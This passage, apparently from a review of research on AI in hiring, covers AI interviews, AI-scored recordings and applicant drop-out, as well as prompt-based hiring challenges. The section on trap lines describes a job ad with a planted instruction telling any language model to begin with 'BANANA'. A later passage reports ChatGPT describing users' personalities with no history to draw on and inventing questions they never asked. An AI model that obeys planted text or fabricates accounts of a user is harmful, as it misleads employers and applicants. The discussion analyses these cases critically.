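The experiments in the Philippines compared AI interviews with human ones, so they show that AI can take over the questioning in that setting without visible harm to the quality of hires. Aka and colleagues instead compared an AI interview with no early interview. Recruiters chose better finalists when they had the report, but a phone call from a human recruiter might have helped just as much. The AI's practical advantage is that few firms could afford to have people interview 6,400 applicants for one job.

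Jabarian and Henkel measured retention among the people hired and, for some of them, productivity. Aka and colleagues have no data on retention or job performance. Their main outcome is whether people passed another interview, and fluent speech, as well as skill, may help people pass.

Both sets of experiments cover jobs that suit an AI interviewer. Customer-service staff talk to strangers on the phone in English, so a phone interview in English closely resembles the work. Junior engineers have to know specific tools, and an LLM can check many of their answers for accuracy. An accounts assistant's knowledge is similarly easy to check, but neither study included such jobs.

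AI interviews probably add less for experienced applicants. Aka and colleagues used records of 4,372 people who applied for 183 kinds of job on micro1's platform and had both an AI interview and a final human interview. They trained two models to predict who would pass the final interview. One used the résumé score and basic facts about the applicant and the job, and the other also used the AI's ratings.

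| Jobs | AUC without AI interview | AUC with AI interview | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| Other | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.08 |

The gain for other jobs was less than half the gain for junior ones, probably because people with longer careers have more informative résumés. All these applicants had already got past a recruiter, so the figures may not hold for everyone who applies. Some hiring managers may also have heard about the AI's ratings before making their decision, which would exaggerate the gains. Aka and colleagues regard their experimental results as the upper end of what an AI interview can achieve.

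Benzell and Fradkin were similarly cautious about applying the Philippine results to other work. After reading the study, Benzell raised his estimate of the chance that AI was the better interviewer from 40% to 90% for call-centre jobs, but only from 25% to between 27% and 30% for jobs in general. Fradkin went from 20% to 75% for call centres, but only from 1% to 5% for other interviews. Interviews for senior jobs can also help persuade the applicant to take the job. Fradkin recalled being impressed by the people one company had chosen to talk to him, and by how hard they pitched the job.

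## AI scoring of recorded interviews and applicants who drop out

Many employers use asynchronous interviews, which are simpler than live AI interviews. Applicants record answers to set questions with no interviewer present, and software or a recruiter scores the recordings later. The best evidence on this format comes from an experiment with about 3,300 applicants for technology jobs in the United States. Having to record an interview drove away more than half of the applicants who would otherwise have continued. Among those who finished, AI scores were better than recruiters' scores at predicting who would find a new job, although neither predicted it well.

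### Recording and scoring the answers

Axios' *Your next job interview could be with a robot* (2022) describes a recorded interview for a senior account manager job. The applicant, Caron Mitchell, first watched a short message from the company's co-founder. Four questions followed, each with half a minute of reading time and a two-minute limit on the answer, and she could not re-record anything. Some systems at the time scored applicants' facial expressions and intonation as well as their words.

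Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, studied a system that scores only the words in applicants' answers. The experiment's registration, *The Supply Effects of Additional Screening in Recruitment*, identifies the platform as HireVue. Applicants got five questions, with a minute to practise each and up to two minutes to answer. One question, meant to assess adaptability, asked about a time they had to change course during an assignment.

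The software transcribes each answer. A language model called RoBERTa then turns the text into a list of numbers that represent its meaning, and a simpler program records which words appear. A regression model uses both to produce scores from 0 to 5 for communication and for one other skill per question, and the system averages the scores.

The vendor trained the regression model on about 125,000 interviews, in which two or three trained raters had scored each answer. The model therefore learned to predict raters' scores rather than job performance.

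Recorded interviews have no follow-up questions, unlike live AI interviews, so an applicant who misunderstands a question can't correct the mistake. But every applicant answers the same questions, which makes the answers easier to compare.

### How many applicants continued

Avery and colleagues advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in April 2024 and received 3,296 applications. They told applicants that they had passed the first stage and randomly assigned them a next step. Those who had to record an interview also learned whether AI or the hiring team would assess it.

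| Next step | Applicants | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest (control) | 667 | 85% |
| Live interview with a person on Zoom | 94 | 68% |
| Recorded audio, assessed by people | 653 | 44% |
| Recorded audio, assessed by AI | 643 | 42% |
| Recorded video, assessed by people | 598 | 39% |
| Recorded video, assessed by AI | 641 | 36% |

Across the four versions with recorded interviews, 40% of applicants continued, which is 53% fewer than in the control group. For live interviews, the drop was 20%. The control group only had to click a link, so the 53% includes the effect of facing any interview.

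The live interview is a fairer comparison, but it included only 94 people, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 59% to 77%. *Who is Deterred by Automated Screening Tools?*, a preliminary summary of the same experiment, reported a 9% drop for live interviews instead of 20%. Even at 59%, live interviews would have kept many more applicants than recorded ones. Reminders to finish the recorded interview made no clear difference.

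Using video instead of audio lowered completion by 6 percentage points, while AI assessment lowered it by about 3 points, which could be chance. Other experiments suggest that AI does put some people off. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, in which participation was about a quarter lower when the researchers disclosed that AI would match people with employers.

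In *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026) found a smaller effect in an online experiment. Participants wrote an application and then decided whether to submit it under four kinds of evaluation, ranging from a human alone to ChatGPT alone. Application rates were 4.6 percentage points lower for women and 3.2 points lower for men with ChatGPT alone than with a human alone. The drop was mostly among people who had avoided competition in an earlier task. Women in this group would have received the best evaluations from ChatGPT, but they applied least often.

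### Women and well-qualified applicants

In Avery and colleagues' experiment, men and women in the control group were about equally likely to continue, but men were 5.1 percentage points more likely than women to complete a recorded interview. The evidence that recording itself deterred women more than men is borderline (p = 0.055). The researchers found no similar pattern by race.

They also report, correctly, that recorded interviews deter the most qualified applicants, but the interviews deterred everyone else about as much. Overall, the share of applicants who continued was 53% lower with a recorded interview than in the control group. Among applicants with résumé scores in the top tenth, it fell from 92% to 44%, a relative drop of 52%. Among the most experienced tenth, it fell from 89% to 36%, a relative drop of 59%. Aka and colleagues overstate these differences when they describe the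 deterrence in this study as concentrated among the most qualified.

The recorded interview in this experiment cut the applicant pool by about half but left its mix of qualifications roughly the same, so it didn't give employers the stronger pool they might hope for. The 75% of applicants who did not finish micro1's live AI interview also seem to have differed little in ability from those who did.

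### Why applicants might refuse

To find out why applicants dropped out, Avery and colleagues ran a second experiment with 606 people from Prolific who had suitable skills and said they would apply for one of the jobs. Half were invited to a recorded video interview and half to a live one, in an invitation they read as part of the experiment. Those invited to the recorded interview rated their likelihood of completing it at 8.0 out of 10, compared with 8.8 for those invited to the live one.

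Those invited to a recorded interview expected more competition than those invited to a live one. They thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants, while the live-interview group thought it had invited 21%. The recorded-interview group also rated the process as less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8. They did not expect lower pay, worse working conditions or an interview that took more effort.

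One applicant told Fortune (2025) that she quit a live AI interview within ten minutes because she didn't want to work for a company that couldn't spare a person to talk to her. Few of the Prolific participants seem to have judged the employer this way.

The researchers estimate that perceived unfairness accounts for about 0.46 points of the 0.76-point gap in likelihood, and expected competition for about 0.15. The fairness estimate is only a correlation, and people who dislike recorded interviews for some other reason may also call them unfair. The evidence on competition is stronger because the researchers randomly assigned what participants were told about it. The average likelihood was 6.5 among those told that 75% of applicants had been invited, and 8.5 among those told 3%.

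Avery and colleagues suggest that employers invite fewer people and tell them they are part of a select group. This might help, although the Prolific participants only imagined applying. Having a manager review the AI's rejections is also a possible remedy. Zhao and Wei cite two studies in which applicants reacted better to an employer that did this.

### The same interviews scored by AI and by recruiters

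Avery and colleagues had both the AI and four professional recruiters score 1,019 of the completed recordings. The recruiters used the same criteria as the AI, but they watched or listened to the recordings, while the AI had only transcripts. The recruiters did not know that an AI was also scoring the applicants.

The AI's scores correlated with the recruiters' scores at 0.43, while the recruiters' scores correlated with each other at 0.66 on 100 interviews that all four of them scored. The AI scored women 0.19 standard deviations higher, relative to other applicants, than the recruiters did. The difference was 0.21 for underrepresented minorities, nearly all of whom were Black or Hispanic in this sample.

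These differences change who ranks at the top. Men made up 59% of the people interviewed, 63% of the top tenth as ranked by recruiters and 42% of the top tenth as ranked by the AI. Underrepresented minorities made up 32% of those interviewed, 30% of the recruiters' top tenth and 42% of the AI's. An employer that shortlisted the AI's top tenth would select men at about half the rate of women, which is below the four-fifths threshold for adverse impact. The scores alone can't show which ranking is more accurate, because nobody knows how good the applicants were.

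To get an outside measure, the researchers looked the applicants up on LinkedIn about a year after they applied and found profiles for 835 of those interviewed. The table shows how much the chance of each outcome changed when a score was one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome on LinkedIn | AI score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 points | +3.9 points |
| Employed, among those unemployed when they applied | +7.9 points | +1.2 points |
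| Senior job title | +6.1 points | −1.2 points |

Avery and colleagues say that AI scores were generally at least twice as predictive as recruiters' scores. On their main outcome, a new job or role, the AI score is slightly less than twice as predictive when each score is used alone. When both scores are in the same model, the AI's figure is 6.8 points and the recruiters' falls to 0.9. Software that scored only résumés also did slightly better than the recruiters, at about 5 points.

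The AI's lead is smaller in absolute terms. Its score explained 2% of the variation in who got a new job or role, and the recruiters' score explained 0.6%. If the scores follow a bell curve, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.58 for the AI and 0.54 for the recruiters, where 0.5 is chance. The difference is also uncertain, because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level for both job-finding outcomes.

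The result for seniority is statistically stronger but harder to interpret. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance, and a person's job title mostly reflects their career before the interview. After the researchers controlled for experience, education and similar factors, the link between the AI's score and seniority was only borderline significant.

### What a new job can and can't show

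A new job on LinkedIn is a poor measure of performance in the advertised job. Any change of title or employer counts as a success, even if a programmer leaves for a worse job, while staying in a good job counts as a failure. Some people also don't keep their profiles up to date, although the main results were similar among those who had recently been active on the site.

Even a good new job mainly shows that another employer wanted the applicant, so this measure is closer to a job offer than to job performance.

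Most of the Fortune 100 used the platform, so some applicants were probably scored by the same or similar software when they applied elsewhere. If so, the AI score would predict who got a job partly because other employers had relied on such scores. The study can't show how much this affected the result.

Among people willing to record an interview, an AI that read the transcripts was probably somewhat better than individual recruiters at identifying who would find work. It is unknown whether the AI would also have chosen better employees.

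### Time of day, first answers and bunched scores

One possible reason the AI outperformed human raters, despite being trained on human ratings, is that each training interview had two or three raters, whose individual quirks partly cancel out. But this can explain only a little of the gap. The correlation between recruiters was 0.66, so averaging three recruiters' scores would make them about 14% more predictive. That would raise their correlation with getting a new job from about 0.08 to 0.09, compared with 0.14 for the AI.

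Avery and colleagues propose three biases in the recruiters' judgements. The first is a time-of-day effect. Each recruiter scored about 250 interviews in random order over 15 days. Scores were low in the late morning, rose around midday, levelled off and rose again in the evening. Because the order was random, differences between applicants are unlikely to explain the pattern. The recruiters' scores also became worse at predicting whether applicants got new jobs as the day went on, perhaps because the recruiters were tired.

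The paper contrasts this with the AI's scores, which stayed flat throughout the day. However, the comparison uses the times when recruiters scored the interviews. The flat scores therefore confirm that good and bad interviews were spread evenly over the recruiters' day, but they don't test whether the AI's scoring changes with the time of day.

The second bias is anchoring, or relying too heavily on a first impression. The recruiters' scores for the first answer correlated above 0.80 with their scores for each later answer, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI. Adding scores for the later answers steadily improved predictions based on the AI's scores, but barely improved those based on the recruiters' scores.

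This is consistent with anchoring, but recruiters may also have formed an overall impression from the applicant's voice and manner. Each answer was also scored for communication, and a good communicator should do well on all five answers. The researchers could have distinguished between these explanations by giving different recruiters the same answers in a different order.

The third bias is what they call rating compression, a reluctance to use the whole scale. Nearly half of the human scores fell between 3 and 4 out of 5, and many were identical. "Compression" is a misleading name, because the recruiters used fewer distinct values than the AI but spread their scores at least as widely. The standard errors in the paper's regressions imply a standard deviation of about 1.0 point for human scores and about 0.75 for AI scores.

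The recruiters gave so many applicants the same score that the cut-off for their top tenth was the same as for their top quarter. An employer who wanted only the top tenth would have had to choose among the tied applicants some other way. Recruiters whose scores varied more tended to predict new jobs better, but this is weak evidence because there were only four recruiters.

### When better scores make up for a smaller pool

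An employer that replaces live interviews with recorded ones may get more accurate scores but fewer people to choose from. If it invites 1,000 applicants, then at the rates in the experiment, 680 would attend a live interview but only 400 would record one. Assume that those who drop out are as good on average as those who stay, that live interviews have a predictive validity of 0.30, and that AI scores of the recordings have a validity of 0.40.

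If scores and performance follow a bell curve, then

average performance of those hired = validity × their average score,

with both averages measured in standard deviations above the mean for all applicants. When the employer hires 100 people, it takes the top 15% of the live interviews, whose average score is 1.56, or the top 25% of the recorded ones, whose average is 1.27. Their expected performance is 0.30 × 1.56 = 0.47 and 0.40 × 1.27 = 0.51.

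| People hired | Performance after live interviews | Performance after recorded interviews | Advantage in validity needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 23% |
| 300 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 111% |

With 10 vacancies, the recorded interviews lead to clearly better hires, because plenty of strong applicants remain and the AI is better at finding them. With 300 vacancies, the employer has to hire three-quarters of the applicants who finished the recorded interview, so accurate scores can't help much. Live interviews would then lead to better hires despite being less accurate, unless the validity of the recorded interviews was more than twice that of the live ones.

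The manufacturer with one vacancy for an accounts assistant could therefore lose half its applicants and still benefit from recorded interviews, if the scores were really better. Losing half would be a bigger problem for a firm that hires customer-service staff all year. If strong applicants were more likely than others to drop out, recorded interviews would do worse in every row of the table.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of interviewing. Few employers would hold 680 live interviews to fill 10 vacancies, and an employer that could afford only 50 would first need to screen applicants some other way.

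The two validities are invented. In the study by Avery and colleagues, recruiters and AI both scored recordings, and no one scored the live interviews. So their figures can't show whether a recorded interview scored by AI predicts performance better than a conversation with a recruiter.

### When applicants choose their interviewer

An employer could try to avoid losing applicants by letting them choose between a human and an AI interviewer. But the employer can also learn something about applicants from their choice. In the Philippine experiment, the 78% who chose the AI did slightly worse on the tests than the others.

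In an invented example, 50 of 100 applicants are strong and 50 are weak. If 35 of the strong applicants and 43 of the weak ones choose the AI, 78 choose it in total, as in the experiment. Of those 78, 45% are strong, compared with 68% of the 22 who choose a person. Between two applicants who interviewed equally well, an employer that knew these figures would prefer the one who had chosen a person.

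Jabarian and Reshidi used the experiment's data on choices, hiring decisions and retention to build a model of this behaviour. According to Chicago Booth, they compared three situations:

| Situation in the model | Employers | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Employers ignore the choice | Lose | Gain overall, as employers hire more strong and weak applicants |
| Employers use the choice, but applicants don't know | Gain | Strong ones gain, weak ones lose |
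| Employers use the choice and applicants know | Gain slightly | Strong ones gain slightly, weak ones lose |

In the first situation, employers lose because applicants choose the interviewer who will make them look better, and employers don't account for this when they read the results. In the second, employers do account for it and find stronger applicants more easily. In the third, applicants anticipate the employer's reaction when they choose. If more of the weak applicants in the example chose a human interviewer to appear strong, employers would learn less from that choice.

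Only the data on choices, hiring decisions and retention come from real applicants. The gains and losses in the three situations come from the model, so they depend on its assumptions about how people choose. The finding that combining human and AI screening gives the best overall results also comes from simulations.

In the model, letting applicants choose between an AI and a human interviewer, which is meant to make them more comfortable, could hurt weaker applicants if employers use the choice against them. Chicago Booth suggests that future rules might limit how employers use that choice or require them to assign interviewers arbitrarily. Arbitrary assignment would prevent employers from judging applicants by their choice, but it would also force some applicants who prefer a person to talk to an AI.

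## Challenges built around prompts

Some employers have responded to AI-written applications by building part of the hiring process around a prompt, an instruction to an AI. These challenges come in four kinds, and an employer learns something different from each.

| Challenge | What the applicant faces | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trap line | A line in the advertisement that only an automated applicant would obey | Whether the applicant checked the AI's text before sending it |
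| Unaided question | An open question to answer without AI | Interest and writing skill, if the applicant keeps to the rule |
| AI-assisted task | Work to do with AI, in which the employer also judges the prompts or transcript | Skill at the work and at directing an AI |
| Assistant report | A prompt to run in the applicant's own AI assistant, which then describes the applicant | How the applicant wants to appear |

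### Trap lines in advertisements

Intrinsic, a start-up that makes software for dealing with online abuse, set a trap of this sort in 2024. The company had about seven people and was getting a lot of spammy applications, cofounder Karine Mellata explains in Business Insider's *I'm a tech startup founder* (2024). It added a line to its job descriptions telling any large language model (LLM) to start its answer with "BANANA". If an applicant's software fed the whole advertisement to an LLM, the answer might then start with that word.

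Intrinsic put the prompt in square brackets in the middle of one listing's role description, where any reader could see it, although the article's headline describes the prompt as hidden.

The trap caught one application, for a software engineering job. Mellata had not expected to catch anyone, because applicants can tell their own AI to ignore such instructions. She thinks most people who copied and pasted their answers noticed the word and deleted it. Other applications still looked LLM-written because they were too long or paraphrased the company's mission statement. She doesn't give the number of applications, so the share the trap caught is unknown. As an unplanned benefit, some engineers noticed the line, liked it and mentioned it when they applied.

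Even a much more effective trap would miss most automated applications. If 400 of 1,000 applications were automated and a trap caught 30% of them, it would miss 280. If it also caught 1% of the rest, perhaps because a few people add the word as a joke, it would wrongly flag 6 applications.

| | Automated | Other | Total | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 40% |
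| Caught | 120 | 6 | 126 | 95% |
| Remaining | 280 | 594 | 874 | 32% |

Of the applications the trap catches, 95% are automated, but removing everything it catches lowers the automated share of the remaining applications only from 40% to 32%. To lower that share to 10%, the trap would have to catch about 84% of the automated applications.

The trap is also less reliable when few applications are automated. If only 50 of the 1,000 applications were automated, it would catch 15 of those and about 10 of the other 950, so about four in ten of the applicants it caught would have done nothing wrong.

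Traps become less effective once people know about them. A company that sells application software can remove the trap lines for all its customers with one update, and AI developers have been training models to ignore instructions planted in text that users paste in. If the catch rate in the first example fell from 30% to 5%, the automated share would be 39%, close to its starting level, and the trap would still catch six other applicants. Changing the wording helps only until applicants' software looks for any instruction addressed to an AI.

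A trap mostly detects carelessness. It catches a strong programmer who sends the letter unread but not a weak one who rereads it. Carelessness can matter to an employer. A manufacturer might worry that an accounts assistant who doesn't read her own application won't read invoices either. But a single slip by someone applying for dozens of jobs is weak evidence of how carefully they would do this job.

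A trap at least produces a definite sign, whereas recruiters who rely on their impression of a text or a person often get it wrong. *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (Cawley, 2026) reports a survey in which 90% of recruiters admitted rejecting real candidates they mistook for AI. This is a share of recruiters, so it doesn't show how many candidates were wrongly rejected.

### Anthropic's question and its changes of policy

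Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, asked job applicants not to use AI assistants in their applications. Its application form, which Willison (2025) copied out on 2 February 2025, required applicants to confirm that they had read this request and then explain why they wanted to work there. According to the form, great answers were often 200 to 400 words long. Anthropic wanted to see applicants' personal interest "without mediation through an AI system" and to judge how well they communicated unaided.

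The rule was still in place in May, when Burleigh found it on all of Anthropic's roughly 200 job postings (*Anthropic issues ironic warning to job applicants*, 2025). The company relaxed it in July. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) asks applicants to write the first draft themselves, then lets them refine it with Claude. They may also use Claude to prepare for interviews, but not to invent experience. They may not use it in take-home tests or live interviews unless the company says so.

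Burleigh's follow-up, *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn* (2025), dates the original ban to May, but Willison's copy shows it was at least three months older. Burleigh suggests that the ban was hard to police and looked unfair when Anthropic used Claude to write job descriptions and improve interview questions. Anthropic says it changed the policy because it wants people who are good at working with AI.

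Answers written without AI would again signal effort, as they did before LLMs, but the employer can't tell whether an applicant used AI. An applicant who ignores the ban needs five minutes, while one who respects it may need an hour and still produce clumsier prose. An employer that rewards polish therefore favours the people who broke its rule. Anthropic's July policy reduces the disadvantage for honest applicants by letting everyone polish their answers with AI, but the company still has to take applicants' word that they wrote the first draft themselves.

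Burleigh cites a 2024 CV Genius survey in which about 74% of hiring managers said they could spot AI in an application, though this measures their confidence, not their accuracy.

An open question can still expose the laziest use of AI, whether or not the employer bans it. The news organisation The Markup (2026) found applicants following the same formula in their answers. They wrote "I'm particularly interested in", followed by a summary of the second section of its About page, and "While I haven't worked in journalism before", followed by a summary of the job posting. A few answers included the words "ChatGPT says", and one applicant claimed to have built The Markup's website. The Markup took the advertisement off three job boards in less than a day and looked for applicants through its own outreach instead.

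Any one of those formulaic answers might have passed as dull but sincere, and only someone who reads many of them together would see the pattern. An applicant who rewrites the LLM's first draft, or gives it personal details to use, would not fit the pattern.

### Tests that models learned to pass

Software companies have long given candidates programming problems, either live or as take-home tests. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Tech hiring*, a hiring manager writes that one candidate, asked to change the colour of a button in the two-file program he had submitted, couldn't find the button.

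Employers that tried their own questions on AI found that it handled them well. At the design software company Canva, AI tools produced correct, well-documented solutions to the company's computer science questions in seconds, according to Newton's *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist*. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, used to ask candidates to find the faults in a piece of code. GitLab's *AI-Native Hiring Working Group*, a plan from April 2026, says AI assistants can now find 90% to 99% of common faults.

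Hiring managers disagree about which format to use instead. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring firm owned by Cisco, moved towards take-home tests in 2025 because candidates were cheating with AI in live coding interviews, its manager writes in *Ghosts in the Interview Loop and Avoiding AI Taylorism*, published in Hatch. The hiring manager with the button thinks take-home tests don't work either.

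*Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, January 2026) gives the most detailed account of a test losing its value. Hume designed a take-home test for Anthropic's performance engineers, whose job is to make programs run faster on specialised chips. Candidates speed up a program on a simulated chip, and more than 1,000 have taken the test since early 2024. Anthropic lets candidates use AI on this test.

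| Version | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Original, four hours | Speed up a program that searches through trees of data | Claude Opus 4 beat almost all human candidates |
| Second, two hours | The parts of the same problem where Opus 4 had struggled | Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result |
| Abandoned draft | Rearrange data on a chip without causing memory conflicts | Opus 4.5 solved it in testing |
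| Third | Puzzles with a tiny, very restrictive set of instructions | People could still beat Opus 4.5 |

A strong model effectively sets a minimum score. If a model working alone would get 70 points, candidates who would get 40 or 60 by themselves can both give it the test and get 70, so the employer can distinguish only among people who would do better than that. Hume writes that by May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by leaving the whole test to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Opus 4 raised the minimum so far that only the strongest candidates stood out, and no candidates stood out with Opus 4.5.

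Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume disliked the idea because a ban would be hard to enforce and people use AI in the job itself. Others wanted to pass only candidates who did substantially better than Claude Code alone. But candidates typically spend half of the two hours understanding the problem, so they would always be catching up with Claude, and their best strategy might be to watch it work.

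The puzzles worked because few people write programs with such odd restrictions, which left a model little text to learn from. By contrast, engineers have struggled with the data-rearranging problem for years and written plenty about it, which is partly why Opus 4.5 could solve it. Hume regrets the loss of realism, which also creates a problem the article doesn't discuss. The evidence that work samples predict performance comes from tests that resemble the job, so it is a poor guide to a test deliberately made unlike the job. The puzzles may not keep working, either. People could beat one model in January 2026, but that shows little about how they would do against models released since.

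Hume says the original test predicted job performance. One early candidate scored far above the rest, joined, and soon worked around a software bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from university and were hired because of their test results. This is better evidence than most employers offer, because it concerns work done after hiring. But Hume chose these examples and gives no figures comparing scores with performance across the dozens of people hired. In early evidence on the puzzles, scores correlate with the quality of candidates' past work, which an employer could partly judge without a test.

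### Watching candidates work with AI

Several employers now let candidates use AI in interviews and judge how they use it. Canva announced in June 2025 that it expected candidates for its main engineering jobs to use AI in technical interviews. A month later, 404 Media's *Meta is going to let job candidates use AI during coding tests* reported similar plans for some jobs at Meta. Google is trying out coding interviews with its Gemini model for junior and mid-level engineers on some US teams, according to Northeastern University's *Google’s AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026).

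Canva had to change the questions along with the rules. It used to set small, well-defined exercises such as Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation that many programmers have written. In a newer question, candidates create a system to control take-offs and landings at a busy airport. They have to ask what the system must do, divide up the work and check what the AI produces. Newton reports that candidates with little experience of AI often struggled, and attributes this to a lack of judgement in guiding it. Some of them may just have been new to the tools, a problem that a few weeks in the job would fix.

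Candidates also differ in which tools they can afford. GitLab plans to give everyone temporary access to its own assistant, so that the interview measures skill rather than which tools people already pay for. The software company Craft requires all applicants, including those for jobs outside engineering, to show something they have built with AI. Craft offers junior applicants AI credits to build it with, according to its *How we hire in 2026* (2026).

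The practice has spread beyond software. The Irish Times' *Job interviews are becoming AI tests* (2026) describes candidates for non-technical roles having to show how they would use AI tools. The consulting firm McKinsey is testing a slightly different exercise this autumn on hundreds of candidates for entry-level jobs in North America. Stenlund's *Konsultjättens krav* (2026) explains that candidates argue a case with an AI avatar that plays a client, and the firm looks at how they deal with unexpected questions. Candidates don't use the AI as a tool, so the exercise shows how they handle clients rather than how they write prompts.

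Rootly, which makes software for handling technical failures, asks candidates to build a small version of its product at home and submit the code, a short video and the transcripts of their sessions with AI. In *Re-thinking candidate take-homes in the AI Era*, Rootly's chief technology officer, Rousseau (2026), describes two submissions with almost identical code. One candidate had split the problem into phases, asked the AI about unusual cases and corrected it when it mishandled repeated messages. The other had pasted in the whole specification, accepted most of the output and typed "fix it" when something broke. Rousseau concluded that they were completely different engineers.

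That may well be right, but the example isn't enough to show it. Both candidates delivered the same product, and the second probably did so with less effort. The first would be the better hire if later problems were harder, or if somebody had to explain the code when it failed. Only the candidates' later work could show that. Standards for good prompting also become outdated quickly. Pasting in a whole specification was a sign of laziness when models lost track of long instructions, but it becomes sensible as models improve.

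A transcript made at home can also be staged. A candidate can solve the problem in one session, work out where the AI goes wrong, and then record a second session in which she catches every mistake immediately. Candidates have more reason to do this as employers give transcripts more weight.

Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles, avoids this by having candidates do the work during the interview. *Hiring Engineers for the Age of Agents* (Viswanadha, Altman and Feldman, 2026) describes a 45-minute coding task without AI. At a later stage, candidates spend 45 minutes designing a system and two hours building it with any AI model, then demonstrate the result to a panel of engineers and explain their decisions. The task without AI lets the company check that candidates understand code, which the longer task shows less clearly. Interviewers rated the new format lowest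 for judging the elegance of a candidate's code.

The company tried this in about 30 real interviews and surveyed the 15 interviewers. In 86% of responses they said it gave them a better idea of whether the candidate could work there, and in 91% they said they were more confident in their decision. Confidence is weak evidence, though, since interviewers have also long trusted unstructured interviews, which predict performance poorly. It is slightly stronger evidence here because the company deliberately included its most sceptical senior engineers.

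### A report from the applicant's own assistant

In February 2026, a Reddit user described an interviewer who told them to open ChatGPT on their phone and type a prompt, which Ohio Employer Law Blog's *Your ChatGPT history as a hiring test?* (2026) quotes as "Based on my past conversations, can you analyze my behavioral tendencies?" Nobody has confirmed the story. The same month, Blogchatter's *Your ChatGPT history is not your resume* (2026) discussed a founder who claimed on LinkedIn to have hired a borderline candidate after looking through their ChatGPT history. The founder may have posted the claim to get attention. The two stories are not good evidence that employers do this often, but the idea is easy to copy and worth examining.

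An AI assistant's report on an applicant is appealing because people talk to the assistant for months without an employer in mind, so the record of those conversations might be franker than a cover letter. One Blogchatter contributor writes prompts like detailed briefs to a junior colleague, and an employer could learn something about her from reading them. But the report is only the assistant's summary of the record, and the applicant influences nearly everything that goes into it.

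Suppose the manufacturer asks applicants for the accounts job to run the prompt in their AI assistant at home and paste in the answer. An applicant can first delete old conversations, or spend a week asking it thoughtful questions about accruals. She can add to the prompt that she is applying for an accounts job and wants the answer to stress accuracy. She can run it again until she likes the result, try a different assistant, and edit the text before sending it. The manufacturer sees only the text she sends, so it can't tell which of these things she did.

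Repeated attempts alone can remove most of the information that a result gives about an applicant. In an invented example, half of the applicants are careful, and an assistant describes a careful person as "meticulous" in 60% of runs and a careless person in 30%. If the runs are independent, a careful applicant who makes five attempts has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.4⁵) of getting the word at least once, and a careless applicant has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵).

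| What applicants do | Careful applicants who submit "meticulous" | Careless applicants who submit it | Chance that an applicant who submits it is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the first answer | 60% | 30% | 67% |
| Send the best of five | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| Edit the answer | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The chance would be 50% without a report. Retrying for an hour is no harder for a careless applicant than for a careful one, so the report fails as a costly signal for the same reason an AI-written letter does.

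The example generously assumes that the assistant knows something about carefulness. *Of course, I got curious* (2026) reports that when its writer ran the prompt, the answer described him as a structured, curious and pragmatic thinker who checked facts. He pointed out that this reflected how he used such tools, nearly always to solve a practical problem. Someone who mainly asks ChatGPT about a sick parent would presumably get a different description, whatever she is like at work.

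AI assistants sometimes answer even when they have no past conversations to draw on. A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, who had always kept history switched off, tried the prompt in two assistants. ChatGPT still analysed the commenter's personality, while Claude looked for past conversations, found none and said it couldn't answer. The Daily Dot describes a similar problem with a social media trend in which people asked ChatGPT to name the most ridiculous thing they had asked it that year. In a number of cases, it made up questions they had never asked. These are anecdotes, and assistants' memory features keep changing, but an employer reading a confident answer can't tell whether it is based on any past conversations.

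A report of this sort is self-presented evidence, meaning that the applicant produces it and the employer can't check it independently. It still shows how the applicant wants to appear and that she followed an instruction. If it mentions that she built a spreadsheet to reconcile supplier accounts, the interviewer can ask how the spreadsheet worked, and her answer will be more useful than the report. The manufacturer could also ask her to mark what the assistant got wrong and explain why, as a small test of how critically she reads AI output, although an LLM could write those comments too.

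Supervision would fix only part of this. If the applicant runs the prompt in front of the interviewer, as in the Reddit story, the employer controls the wording and the number of attempts and can see that nobody has edited the answer. But she can still prepare the stored history beforehand, and the assistant can still make things up. She also can't read the answer before the interviewer does. Many people discuss their health or their families with an assistant, and Ohio Employer Law Blog warns that the prompt could amount to a medical inquiry, which US disability law forbids before a job offer. Some applicants couldn't comply because their history is in a company account they aren't free to share.

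To remove the influence of the history, the employer would have to give everyone a fresh account and the same material. The assistant would then have no information about the applicant, so asking it to describe her would be pointless. The employer could instead give her a task to do with the assistant, as Canva and Applied Intuition already do.

### Evidence on interviews and job performance

No study seems to link any of these challenges to interview success or job performance, although research on such new formats may have been missed. None of the employers cites one. Newton writes that Canva's interviews provide "strong predictive signals about candidate performance" but gives no data. Hume's examples from Anthropic are the closest these accounts come to evidence about the work itself. GitLab's plan requires at least three pilot interviews and feedback from the people involved before a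 final recommendation, which is enough to check that the format runs smoothly but far too little to establish whether it picks better engineers.

Indirect evidence favours the AI-assisted task, especially under supervision. Studies have found that conventional work samples predict job performance moderately well, and a task done with the tools of the job is a work sample. But those studies scored only the finished work, usually from people working without AI, so they don't support Rootly's practice of scoring the prompts as well.

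On Freelancer.com, time spent on an application still predicted good work after LLMs arrived, so an answer to an unaided question could be informative if it really took an hour of thought. But an employer who reads 300 words about why somebody wants the job can't tell how long the answer took to write.

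## Rising application volume and manipulation of screeners

AI affects both what applications contain and how many an employer receives, because people send more when each one takes less work. On LinkedIn, applicants per open job in the US have doubled since 2022. A weak job market probably explains much of that rise, and some measures of application volume fell in 2026.

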